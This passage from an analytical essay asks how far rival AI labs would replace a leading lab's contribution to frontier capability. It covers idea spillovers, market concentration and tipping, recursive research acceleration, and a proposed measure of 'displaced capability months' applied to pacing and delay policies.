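Replacement could be nearly complete even if ideas are non-rival. S may keep its best ideas secret, in which case its rivals have nothing to lose. Or its ideas may reach everybody but be redundant, because A and B were about to have them too.

DeepSeek's R1 supports the second possibility more than the 130-day gap suggests. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It may have learned from o1 that it should spend more on this line of work, but it already had the main tool.

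Even a lab that does learn from S may be able to learn the same things from another lab. Bosetti and De Cian's model calculates how much a country learns from the leaders by multiplying how far behind it is by how much it knows relative to them, because a country that knows very little can't use what others discover. If we apply this rule to the three labs, with capability levels standing in for knowledge, B learns 6 × 18/24, or 4.5, from S. If S disappears, A becomes the leader and B learns 4 × 18/22, or about 3.3, from A, which is only about a quarter less. A was learning 1.8 from S and now has nobody ahead of it to learn from. The rule comes from a model of countries and energy technology, so these figures aren't estimates, but they show why S's ideas could be redundant for the lab in third place and not for the one in second.

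There is no good measurement of how redundant a leading lab's ideas are. The best evidence would come from comparing ideas the lab published with ideas of similar importance that it kept secret. If rivals arrived at both equally fast, publication made little difference, and they would probably have found the published ideas on their own. If they took three months to arrive at the published ideas and a year to arrive at the secret ones, they had been learning from the lab. A lab could make this comparison for its own past discoveries, since it knows what it kept secret and can see when the same ideas turn up elsewhere.

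When rivals began their projects matters more than when they released products. If A's internal records show that it was already running large experiments on an idea before S's product came out, S contributed at most some encouragement. If A dropped another approach and reassigned its researchers in the weeks after the release, S probably saved A a good deal of time. Outsiders rarely see such records, though former employees, court cases and technical reports occasionally reveal them.

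Distillation leaves traces that are easier to find. A model trained on another's answers may repeat its odd phrasings or mistakes, and the lab that sold the answers can look for accounts that bought unusually many. If a rival's progress slowed after S blocked such accounts, that would be evidence that it depended on S in particular. If the rival switched to another lab's model and kept progressing at the same rate, it would have been learning from S only for convenience.

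## Whether frontier AI is a winner-take-most market

Customers move between labs a few at a time in the calculations so far. In a winner-take-most market, a small lead brings one firm most of the sales, profit or power, and customers tend to switch or stay as a group. If frontier AI works like this, closing Lab S might barely change how much AI people buy but determine which company dominates the market.

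### Four ways a small lead could grow

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in the 1980s that buyers of such products have to guess which network others will join. Brian Arthur showed that early accidents can lock such a market into a worse technology. Korinek and Vipra (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024) think network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social media, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. The effects would be stronger if models became platforms, whose users benefit from the apps other people write. Customers built more than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT in the year after OpenAI began allowing it.

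Scale economies arise because a lab pays to train a model only once. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

How many labs can survive depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster. Suppose customers pay a total of 90 a year, after the cost of serving them, and a frontier model costs 10 to train. The market can support nine labs. If training costs triple every year while payments double, it can support six labs a year later, four after two years and two after three. The actual growth rates look closer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year, and Cunningham,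 Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite about the same growth for lab revenue.

Labs can also learn from their users' data. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish improvements that reach every customer from those that help only the customer who supplied the data, such as an assistant that remembers past conversations. Learning that reaches everyone works much like a network effect, but the gains can shrink as data accumulates. Suppose a model gains 10 points of quality from its first million conversations, and each further million adds half as much as the one before. A lab with four million conversations has gained 18.75 points and a rival with two million has gained 15. The next million adds about 0.6 of a point for the leader and 2.5 for the rival. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by Joshua Gans that lagging firms can gain in this way if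 the returns to data fall fast enough. They also doubt that user data is the main source of better models.

Finally, labs use their own models for AI research, so the lab with the best model may build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop.

Network effects, scale economies and user data all depend on customers, so they mainly raise concerns about sales. The intelligence feedback loop mainly raises concerns about power, because a lab could keep its best model to itself and still pull ahead in capabilities. The two concerns overlap, since a lab that sells more can buy more chips for research.

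### How a market tips

Suppose an incumbent's product has quality 10 and a newcomer's has quality 11. Each product also gains up to 3 points, in proportion to its share of users. Everybody now uses the incumbent's product and gets 13. Anyone who moved alone would get 11, so nobody moves, although they would all get 14 if they moved together.

Let x be the share of users who are with the incumbent. The newcomer's product is the better choice when

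11 + 3(1 − x) > 10 + 3x

which means when x is below two thirds. If slightly more than a third of users left at once, everyone else would have a reason to follow. Economists call this tipping.

If the incumbent closes, all its users move to the newcomer, which becomes the market leader and fully replaces the lost output. Product quality rises from 10 to 11. If the newcomer closed instead, no user would notice.

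An elasticity can't describe this, because it averages small, smooth changes and so implies that a price rise twice as large causes about twice the response. Suppose the incumbent raises its price by an amount that users would trade for one point of quality. Its product is now worth 12 to them against the newcomer's 11, so they all stay. An economist who measured that response would see no one switch and might conclude that the newcomer's product is no substitute. But a price rise worth slightly more than two points would send everyone to the newcomer at once.

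Users are also harder to win back than to lose. Once they have moved, the newcomer's product is worth 14 points to them and the incumbent's is worth 10, so cancelling the price rise would win nobody back. The incumbent would have to offer a discount worth more than four points.

Users differ, so some would leave a product earlier than others. If those differences are small compared with the network effect, the market still switches abruptly from one product to the other. If they are large, users move gradually, and elasticities can describe the change again. How users have moved since 2023 is therefore some evidence about which kind of market frontier AI is.

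### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had the kind of early lead that can tip a market toward one firm. Korinek and Vipra cite figures that give OpenAI 39 percent of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, another 30 percent. When Vipra and Korinek first wrote about concentration in 2023, GPT-4 was alone at the top. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

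ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower's count of unique users across apps and websites, reported in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). By the end of May it was 46.4 percent. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026).

That March also brought something like a small test of tipping, when many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War. Uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level, and many of these users seem to have gone to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. In a market with strong network effects, a large enough exodus leads the remaining users to leave too. But ChatGPT regained the lead in downloads within the week, and its app reached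 a billion monthly users in May. The exodus was probably far smaller than a third of all users, so this episode can't rule out tipping. Still, a share that declines over several months suggests weak network effects.

The market looks much less competitive by other measures. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers visits to six chatbots in September 2026, and none of ChatGPT's rivals had 10 percent of them. Session shares may differ from user shares because someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a month and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but adds twenty sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Sensor Tower's figures for time fit this explanation. The average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Weighting the May user shares by these minutes gives ChatGPT about 71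 percent of the time people spend on the three. Many people have apparently tried a rival without giving up ChatGPT.

Even at the lower figure, the market is concentrated. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, and under the 2023 US guidelines a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The squares of the May user shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alone add up to about 3,000.

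The leader among businesses changed within months. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that 35.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's spending data paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic. By April 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. OpenAI objected that its big corporate customers don't pay by credit card. Ramp also counts invoices, as its economist Kharazian explains in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, but firms that negotiate large contracts may not use Ramp.

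The exact size of the lead is also doubtful because Ramp presumably changed its sample or method. OpenAI's June share was seven points above the April figure, but the newsletter Sensemaker describes it as "essentially flat".

Kharazian considers the cost of switching between the two labs' coding tools minimal, which would make it easy for the lead to change suddenly, and then to change again. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of businesses paid both companies, up from 8 percent a year earlier. These firms may be giving different teams different tools, or trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If they are trying out suppliers, the overlap will shrink and the business market could still tip toward one company.

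The top-ranked model changes even faster. Anthropic briefly topped the user leaderboard in March 2024, and Google displaced OpenAI there that August before OpenAI released an update and retook the lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in late November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on research group Epoch AI's capability index.

### Revenue gathers in a few companies

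Revenue, by contrast, has become more concentrated. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 percent of corporate AI spending, up from 67 percent a year earlier. On OpenRouter, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. Nicolas attributes the growing premium to the pace of releases, since the two companies release a new model about every eight weeks and open labs take about twice as long to catch up.

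Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI earned $10 billion, according to Pejic (2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). Anthropic also raised $107 billion when it went public in November, including a private placement. Pejic regards access to capital as the leaders' main protection, because better models cost more to build. He puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models at 55 percent, a figure from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

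Commentators agree that the race is down to two companies but disagree about which two, so second place, at least, is not secure. Parekh named Anthropic and OpenAI on 26 November. Eight days later Pejic named Anthropic and Google, because he doubts that OpenAI can raise enough money.

Scale economies explain this pattern better than network effects do. Training costs keep most firms out, while customers switch among the few that can pay for it. Korinek and Vipra warn that fierce competition now doesn't rule out concentration later. Digital platforms went through years of new entrants and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In November 2024 the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. By 2026, analysts who read Anthropic's prospectus put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 65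 to 85 percent, depending mostly on whether they counted payments to cloud partners and computing for free users as costs. Margins that high may be an early sign of consolidation, though they could shrink if a rival cut its prices.

The small number of remaining companies matters for the replacement argument. If S were one of three leading labs and it closed, most of its revenue would go to the other two, which could spend it on training. They would then replace most of S's output, and the market would be closer to having a single winner.

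### The lab that automates its own research

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes why some people expect a much more lasting lead than any of this. In their view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, human ability no longer limits progress, and each lab advances as fast as its best model allows. Whoever reaches that point first can turn a small lead into an insurmountable one and gain military and economic dominance over everyone else.

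Cunningham and colleagues have worked out when research that feeds on itself would speed up. They measure a lab's progress by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the lab needs half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. More efficient algorithms lead to better models, and better models help to find more efficient algorithms. The total strength of these effects is

E = a + b × c

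where a is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency is one percent higher and models are no better, b is the same for a one percent rise in model capability, and c is the percentage by which capability rises with one percent more efficiency. If E is above 1, progress accelerates even if the lab adds no staff or chips. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant percentage rate, and below 1 it gradually fades, because ideas get harder to find faster than the models improve.

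The model describes a single line of progress, but we can apply it to two labs. Suppose lab A follows the same path as lab S two months later, and neither learns from the other. The table shows S's algorithmic efficiency as a multiple of A's.

| Total strength E | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (progress fades) | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 1 (efficiency triples every year) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
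| 2 (progress accelerates) | 1.15 | 3.00 |

In the last row, S's efficiency would become infinite in month 25. No real system can do that, so only the direction of the change is informative.

A is two months behind S in every row. Acceleration by itself makes each month of the lead worth more but doesn't lengthen the lead. To make the lead permanent, S has to use it, for example to sabotage A, win A's customers or outbid A for chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models already bring a company more revenue, which buys more computing power. If S's revenue grows faster than A's for this reason, A will fall further behind in months as well.

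Imitation instead helps A, which can skip some of the work if S's ideas reach it. Korinek and Vipra recommend that governments make labs share research results and ensure that outsiders quickly get access to the leaders' best tools. Access matters because A can buy S's public model and use it for its own research. The feedback loop favours S only to the extent that S's internal models are better than anything A can buy.

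### What could stop the acceleration

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and 90 percent for experiments. If AI researchers think of ten times as many experiments but the lab can't run any more than before, they will choose better ones but won't make ten times the progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

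A lab can also run out of the kind of improvements that AI finds easily. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to that step can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call a period of fast progress that ends this way a growth spurt. S would pull ahead during a spurt, and A could catch up once S had hit the limit.

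They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at tasks that computers can check, such as making code run faster, but improves much more slowly at other economic tasks. S would then have a large lead in research but a much smaller one in anything it could sell or use to dominate others.

To see whether acceleration has started, they compare how much research progress each capability gain requires with how much it produces. One more point on Epoch AI's capability index takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, so progress would sustain itself if each point also made research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but that it has been getting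 stronger.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small for numbers this rough. The 15 percent assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow threefold a year. One cited estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. With only that change, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs in general are growing ninefold a year, the threshold rises to about 31 percent. The productivity figures are also uncertain. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about fourfold for one of its models.

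At the start of 2026, forecasters doubted that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they put the chance at 18 percent, even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

### Whether leads have been growing

If the feedback loop were already separating the labs, leads should have widened as models became more useful for research. Epoch AI's figures, which Nicolas cites, show that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months since January 2026. Four months now amounts to about eight points on the index. At 9 percent per point, a lab with the better model would be about twice as productive in research as one limited to the open model. Yet the gap has grown by only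 a month, which suggests that imitation or access to the leaders' public models makes up for much of the disadvantage.

The evidence for growing leads is weaker still among the top companies. On the 2024 leaderboard, OpenAI's best model won about 55 percent of comparisons with Google's and 58 percent with Anthropic's. Two years later, the top two labs were tied on Epoch's index. Both labs used AI heavily in their research during this time, so the feedback loop may have helped them about equally.

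Comparisons of public models leave out unreleased ones, however. Parekh describes scores that OpenAI published in November for how well its models predict the next word of a text, before any training in particular skills. The scores measure error, so lower is better. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, scored about 0.76, and an unreleased model scored about 0.73. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 in 2022. Each lab uses its own test data, so the scores can't show whether OpenAI's unreleased model is better than Anthropic's.

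They do show that the model a lab uses for research can be well ahead of the one it sells. Two labs could therefore seem equal to customers while one had a lead that affected the next generation of models. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If that share were much higher at one lab than at the others, and its releases then began to pull ahead, the case for a self-reinforcing lead would be far stronger than it is now.

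## Measuring replacement in months of capability

A lead compares two labs at one moment. Replacement compares two histories, one with the lab and one without it, and months can serve as the unit for both. The frontier at any date is the highest capability level that some lab has reached by then. Choose a level, find out when the frontier reached it, and estimate when it would have got there without the lab. The difference is the lab's displaced capability months at that level:

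displaced months at level L = (date the frontier reaches L without the lab) − (date it reaches L with the lab)

The calculation doesn't use market share. A result of zero months means that rivals fully replaced the lab's contribution to the frontier, which corresponds to a leakage rate of 100 percent. The result has no upper limit, because without the lab, a discovery nobody else was going to make might be delayed by any length of time. It can also be negative, for instance if the lab hired engineers who would have achieved more elsewhere.

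### The gap and the delay

After 24 months, S is at level 24, A at 22 and B at 18. Without S, the frontier would be at level 22, two levels lower. The delay is the time A needs to reach level 24. A has climbed 22 levels in 24 months, or about 0.92 a month, so at that pace it needs another 2.2 months.

This assumes that A would have got just as far without S. Suppose instead that a tenth of A's progress came from S, partly from ideas that spread and partly because A was racing S. Without S, A would be at level 19.8 and climbing 0.825 levels a month. The gap would then be 4.2 levels and the delay 5.1 months. About 2.2 months of the delay is the direct effect of losing the lab in front, and the other 2.9 is the indirect effect of A's slower progress.

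The indirect effect depends heavily on a share that nobody has measured:

| Share of rivals' progress that came from S | A's level without S | Gap in levels | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 percent | 20.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 percent | 19.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 20 percent | 17.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

A could shorten the delay by getting some of S's chips and engineers. If it got enough of them to go 21 percent faster than in the 10 percent row, it would reach level 24 on time.

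The gap between two labs that advance at different speeds grows over time, so the delay also depends on the capability level. The same assumptions give a delay of 2.5 months at level 12, 5.1 months at level 24 and about 10 months at level 48. A claim that a lab has sped up AI by five months should therefore specify the level.

If S shuts down at month 24 instead, A keeps its 22 levels and loses only S's future help. A would reach level 24 2.4 months later, less than half the delay if S had never existed. An employee deciding whether to stay at a lab needs the shorter delay, while a historian judging the founders needs the longer one.

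If S had instead been third, at level 18, with A at 24 and B at 22, removing S would have had no direct effect. If a tenth of A's progress still came from S, the delay would be 2.7 months, but a leader probably learns much less from a lab six levels behind it. If the share were 2 percent, the delay would be about two weeks.

### Estimates of Anthropic's effect

Amodei concedes an indirect effect but doesn't say how large it is. He writes that a leading company can pull its rivals toward better practices more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

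One of the few numerical estimates comes from a 2023 forum exchange about a proposed playbook for careful AI labs. A critic of the playbook guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had shortened the time to powerful AI by three to five months. The critic reasoned that hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT and then GPT-4 for longer instead of answering each new feature with another. Most of the estimate came from the critic's belief that OpenAI had released both products earlier because of Anthropic.

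That is a very large effect for one young company that had just begun to deploy its own model. If the field would have needed 12 to 14 months for what it did in nine, the company accounted for between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the field's speed.

The playbook's author replied that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring powerful AI forward by as many months. Research would have continued if ChatGPT had come out later, and the companies already in the field had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much whenever it came out. The critic answered that early releases attract money, chips and talent, whose effects compound, so powerful AI had been brought forward by at least the shift in release dates. The author said those investments would have come at some point anyway, and making each of them three months earlier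 shouldn't bring powerful AI forward by more than three months. I think most readers would side with the author, at least on the narrow point that a release date is a poor stand-in for a capability date. Neither side had data on what OpenAI would have done.

A later forum post asks the same question and answers "at least a little", though not that much. It says that Anthropic's founding, and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, probably did speed things up significantly. But it says that by the time of writing, several labs were already racing each other, and Anthropic's main effect was to put some pressure on OpenAI to release models less carefully. The post also expresses doubt that Anthropic's research had leaked much, and says its writer knew of little that Anthropic had revealed about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek did. "A little" could mean one week or two months, but the post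 improves on the earlier estimate by separating Anthropic's past effect from its current one.

Some newer evidence about leaks comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So the company believes it knows useful things that its rivals don't. That suggests a lab's ideas are not redundant, but also that their indirect effect is smaller than one might expect, since they don't speed up rivals while they stay secret.

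### What a delayed training run does to the date

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long particular restraints would delay an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. They were responding to Amodei's November 2026 proposal for a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

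In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would cause a median delay of about two months for automated research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would cause delays of about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Under the same modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

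A six-week delay shrinks to two or three days, a ratio of about seventeen to one, because the lab's other research continues. This quantifies a point the playbook's author made in 2023.

These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model whose inputs are guesses. They also apply only to restraint by a lab that continues to exist. They are useful here mainly as a warning against estimating displaced months from product launch dates.

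### How far apart the labs are

The direct effect is easier to check. Epoch AI publishes capability scores with release dates, so we can remove a company from the list and see whether the frontier moves.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. In November and April, a rival's model already had a higher score. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9, on the same day as Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3. Removing Anthropic from those months therefore doesn't move this frontier. Without OpenAI, the frontier would have been delayed, possibly by as much as 103 days, because GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November.

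The scores are too uncertain to rank models that are close together. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 152 to 163, so it could be well ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex or well behind it. A lab's direct effect can also change within weeks. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had a clear lead on another index, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch's. When two labs are tied, removing either has no direct effect, so any effect is indirect.

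According to Amodei, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average, but this figure depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of resampled sets of benchmark results. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. The stricter rule is better for measuring replacement, because we want to know when a rival would probably match S, not when it might conceivably have.

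A lag of this kind also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a displaced month measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In the example the two are close enough, at 2 and 2.2 months, but they can diverge when the leader has just made a large gain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tally of Artificial Analysis scores, shows Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, at 51 points. Fable 5 was then at 60. We can't infer from the 3.4 months how long Zhipu would take to gain the other nine points.

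Cloutier and colleagues measure forward from the first closed model of each era to the open model that matched it, and find that catch-up times are halving. But they attribute the catching up to reverse engineering and distillation, which both require a leader to copy. Without a leader, the followers would have to make the advances themselves. A measured catch-up time is therefore closer to a minimum for the displaced months than to an estimate of them, unless the follower gained nothing from the leader.

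### Skills and models the index leaves out

The lag varies greatly between skills, so Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating it as one distance. Open models trailed by about four months overall, but on hacking skills they were 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, where the best scores had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK government's AI institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

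Suppose S's level 24 is the average of 28 in coding and 20 in biology, and A's level 22 is the average of 20 in coding and 24 in biology. Without S, the average frontier drops by two levels, but the coding frontier drops by eight and the biology frontier stays the same. The average therefore overstates S's effect on the frontier if the worry is engineered viruses, and greatly understates it if the worry is AI that writes its own successor.

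Unreleased models, which Epoch's index mostly leaves out, cause a different problem. If A sells a level-22 model and keeps a level-25 model to itself, removing S lowers the public frontier from 24 to 22 until A releases something better, but leaves the internal frontier at 25. Which frontier matters depends on the danger. Criminals can only use a model they can get hold of, but a lab could lose control of one it never sold.

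S influences A's decision to release. Without a competitor at level 24, A may see no reason to hurry, or it may rush to pick up S's customers. The 2023 critic's figure of three to five months was mostly about the public frontier, whereas the playbook's claim was about what the labs could build.

### What a month contains

Measuring replacement in months rather than index points avoids having to know how much better a level-24 model is than a level-22 one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks can make a small step look large or a large one small. To say that A reached S's level 2.2 months later, we only need to know when A became as good as S.

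How much a delay of 2.2 or 5.1 months matters depends on how much progress a month brings, which keeps changing. Time horizons give a rough way to convert months into progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. In early 2025 this horizon was doubling roughly every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

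A delay of d months divides the time horizon by 2 to the power of d over the doubling time. For 5.1 months this gives

- at a doubling time of 7 months, 2^(5.1/7) ≈ 1.7
- at a doubling time of 3.6 months, 2^(5.1/3.6) ≈ 2.7

At the November 2026 pace, five months of progress takes the frontier from ten-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks. If S moved the frontier forward by five months, models that can now handle 27-hour tasks would handle only ten-hour tasks without S. Five months would have made much less difference in early 2025. So two people can agree that a lab moved the frontier forward by five months and still disagree about whether that is a lot, because they have different years in mind.

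The ratio of 2.7 is more robust than the time horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human experts took. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the ratio between 2.4 and 3.0, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether the humans who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

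More seriously, these horizons may not describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If real work follows the slower trend, its horizon grows by less than a factor of 2.7 in 5.1 months, and the 2.7 figure applies mainly to neat, checkable tasks.

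The example's constant speeds of 1 and 0.92 levels a month are clearly a simplification, because Anthropic's own speed appears to have changed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025, based on a measured ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. With every developer's models included, METR got only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks, so it doesn't prove that the company is pulling away. If A doubled its speed in month 24, it would close a two-level gap in about five weeks.

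### Whether a later frontier is better

So far this discussion has treated a displaced month as neither good nor bad. Critics of a safety-focused lab usually assume that bringing the frontier forward does harm. Many defenders assume this too, which is why they want to show that the number of months is small.

The case for delay is that it gives people time to prepare. Lifland thinks nobody should build AI systems capable of causing human extinction until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and that this will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a five-month delay is worth having but far too short.

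How much a month of delay helps depends on the kind of preparation. Passing a law or strengthening a power grid against cyberattack mostly takes calendar time, so a later frontier helps. Some safety research needs the dangerous model, or something near it, to experiment on. If researchers need six months with a level-24 model before anyone builds level 30, and S's absence postpones both levels by five months, they gain nothing. They gain only if the time between the two levels grows. In the example, S takes six months to get from level 24 to level 30 and A without S would take 7.3, so only 1.3 of the 5.1 months of delay help this research.

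Amodei's waiting period targets this interval. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he thinks even 14 days is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model begins improving its successor as soon as its training ends. The wait also gives people time to study the model.

One argument that delay does harm is that people lose AI's benefits for as long as the delay lasts. Amodei, who entered the field hoping for better treatments for disease, counts these benefits among his reasons for not stopping. He also fears that delay would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

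Delay can also postpone the warning that policymakers get. The playbook's author pointed out in 2023 that policymakers would have paid attention later if ChatGPT had come out later, which should count as a drawback for anyone who hopes for regulation.

The last argument is that S's absence could make a jump in capability come later and faster, because chips keep accumulating whether or not S exists. If computing power for frontier models triples every year, as it roughly has, it grows by about 60 percent in 5.1 months. Suppose A finds an important method 5.1 months later than S would have. A can then apply it at once to 60 percent more computing power than S would have had, so the first model to use the method is stronger and people have had fewer weak versions to learn from. This objection holds only where the missing thing is an idea. If S's absence also means that investors pay for fewer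 chips, less computing power accumulates and the jump is smaller.

### Pacing, and what rivals do about it

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when a country, or the world, gets AIs stronger than some chosen level. Displaced months are defined in nearly the same way, except that the change in timing comes from a lab's absence instead of a policy.

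The two camps in this debate make opposite predictions about rivals. Either they match a lab that slows down, or they carry on and take its place. For the invented labs, the effect on the frontier is easy to work out if A's speed doesn't depend on S:

| S delays level 24 by | A is 2.2 months behind and carries on | A is level with S and carries on | A delays by the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
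| 1.4 months (six weeks) | 1.4 months | none | 1.4 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 months | none | 3 months |
| 12 months | 2.2 months | none | 12 months |

A lab that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race this close. It may be a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic, but the resulting delay to the frontier could be zero, given how close OpenAI was in November.

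The same limit applies between countries. By Amodei's figures, a slowdown confined to the United States could delay the world frontier by perhaps 6 to 12 months. Lifland therefore thinks very low risk probably requires a deal with China, and IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify such a deal. A US slowdown might delay the frontier by longer than that, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes those labs have begun to fall behind since Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder.

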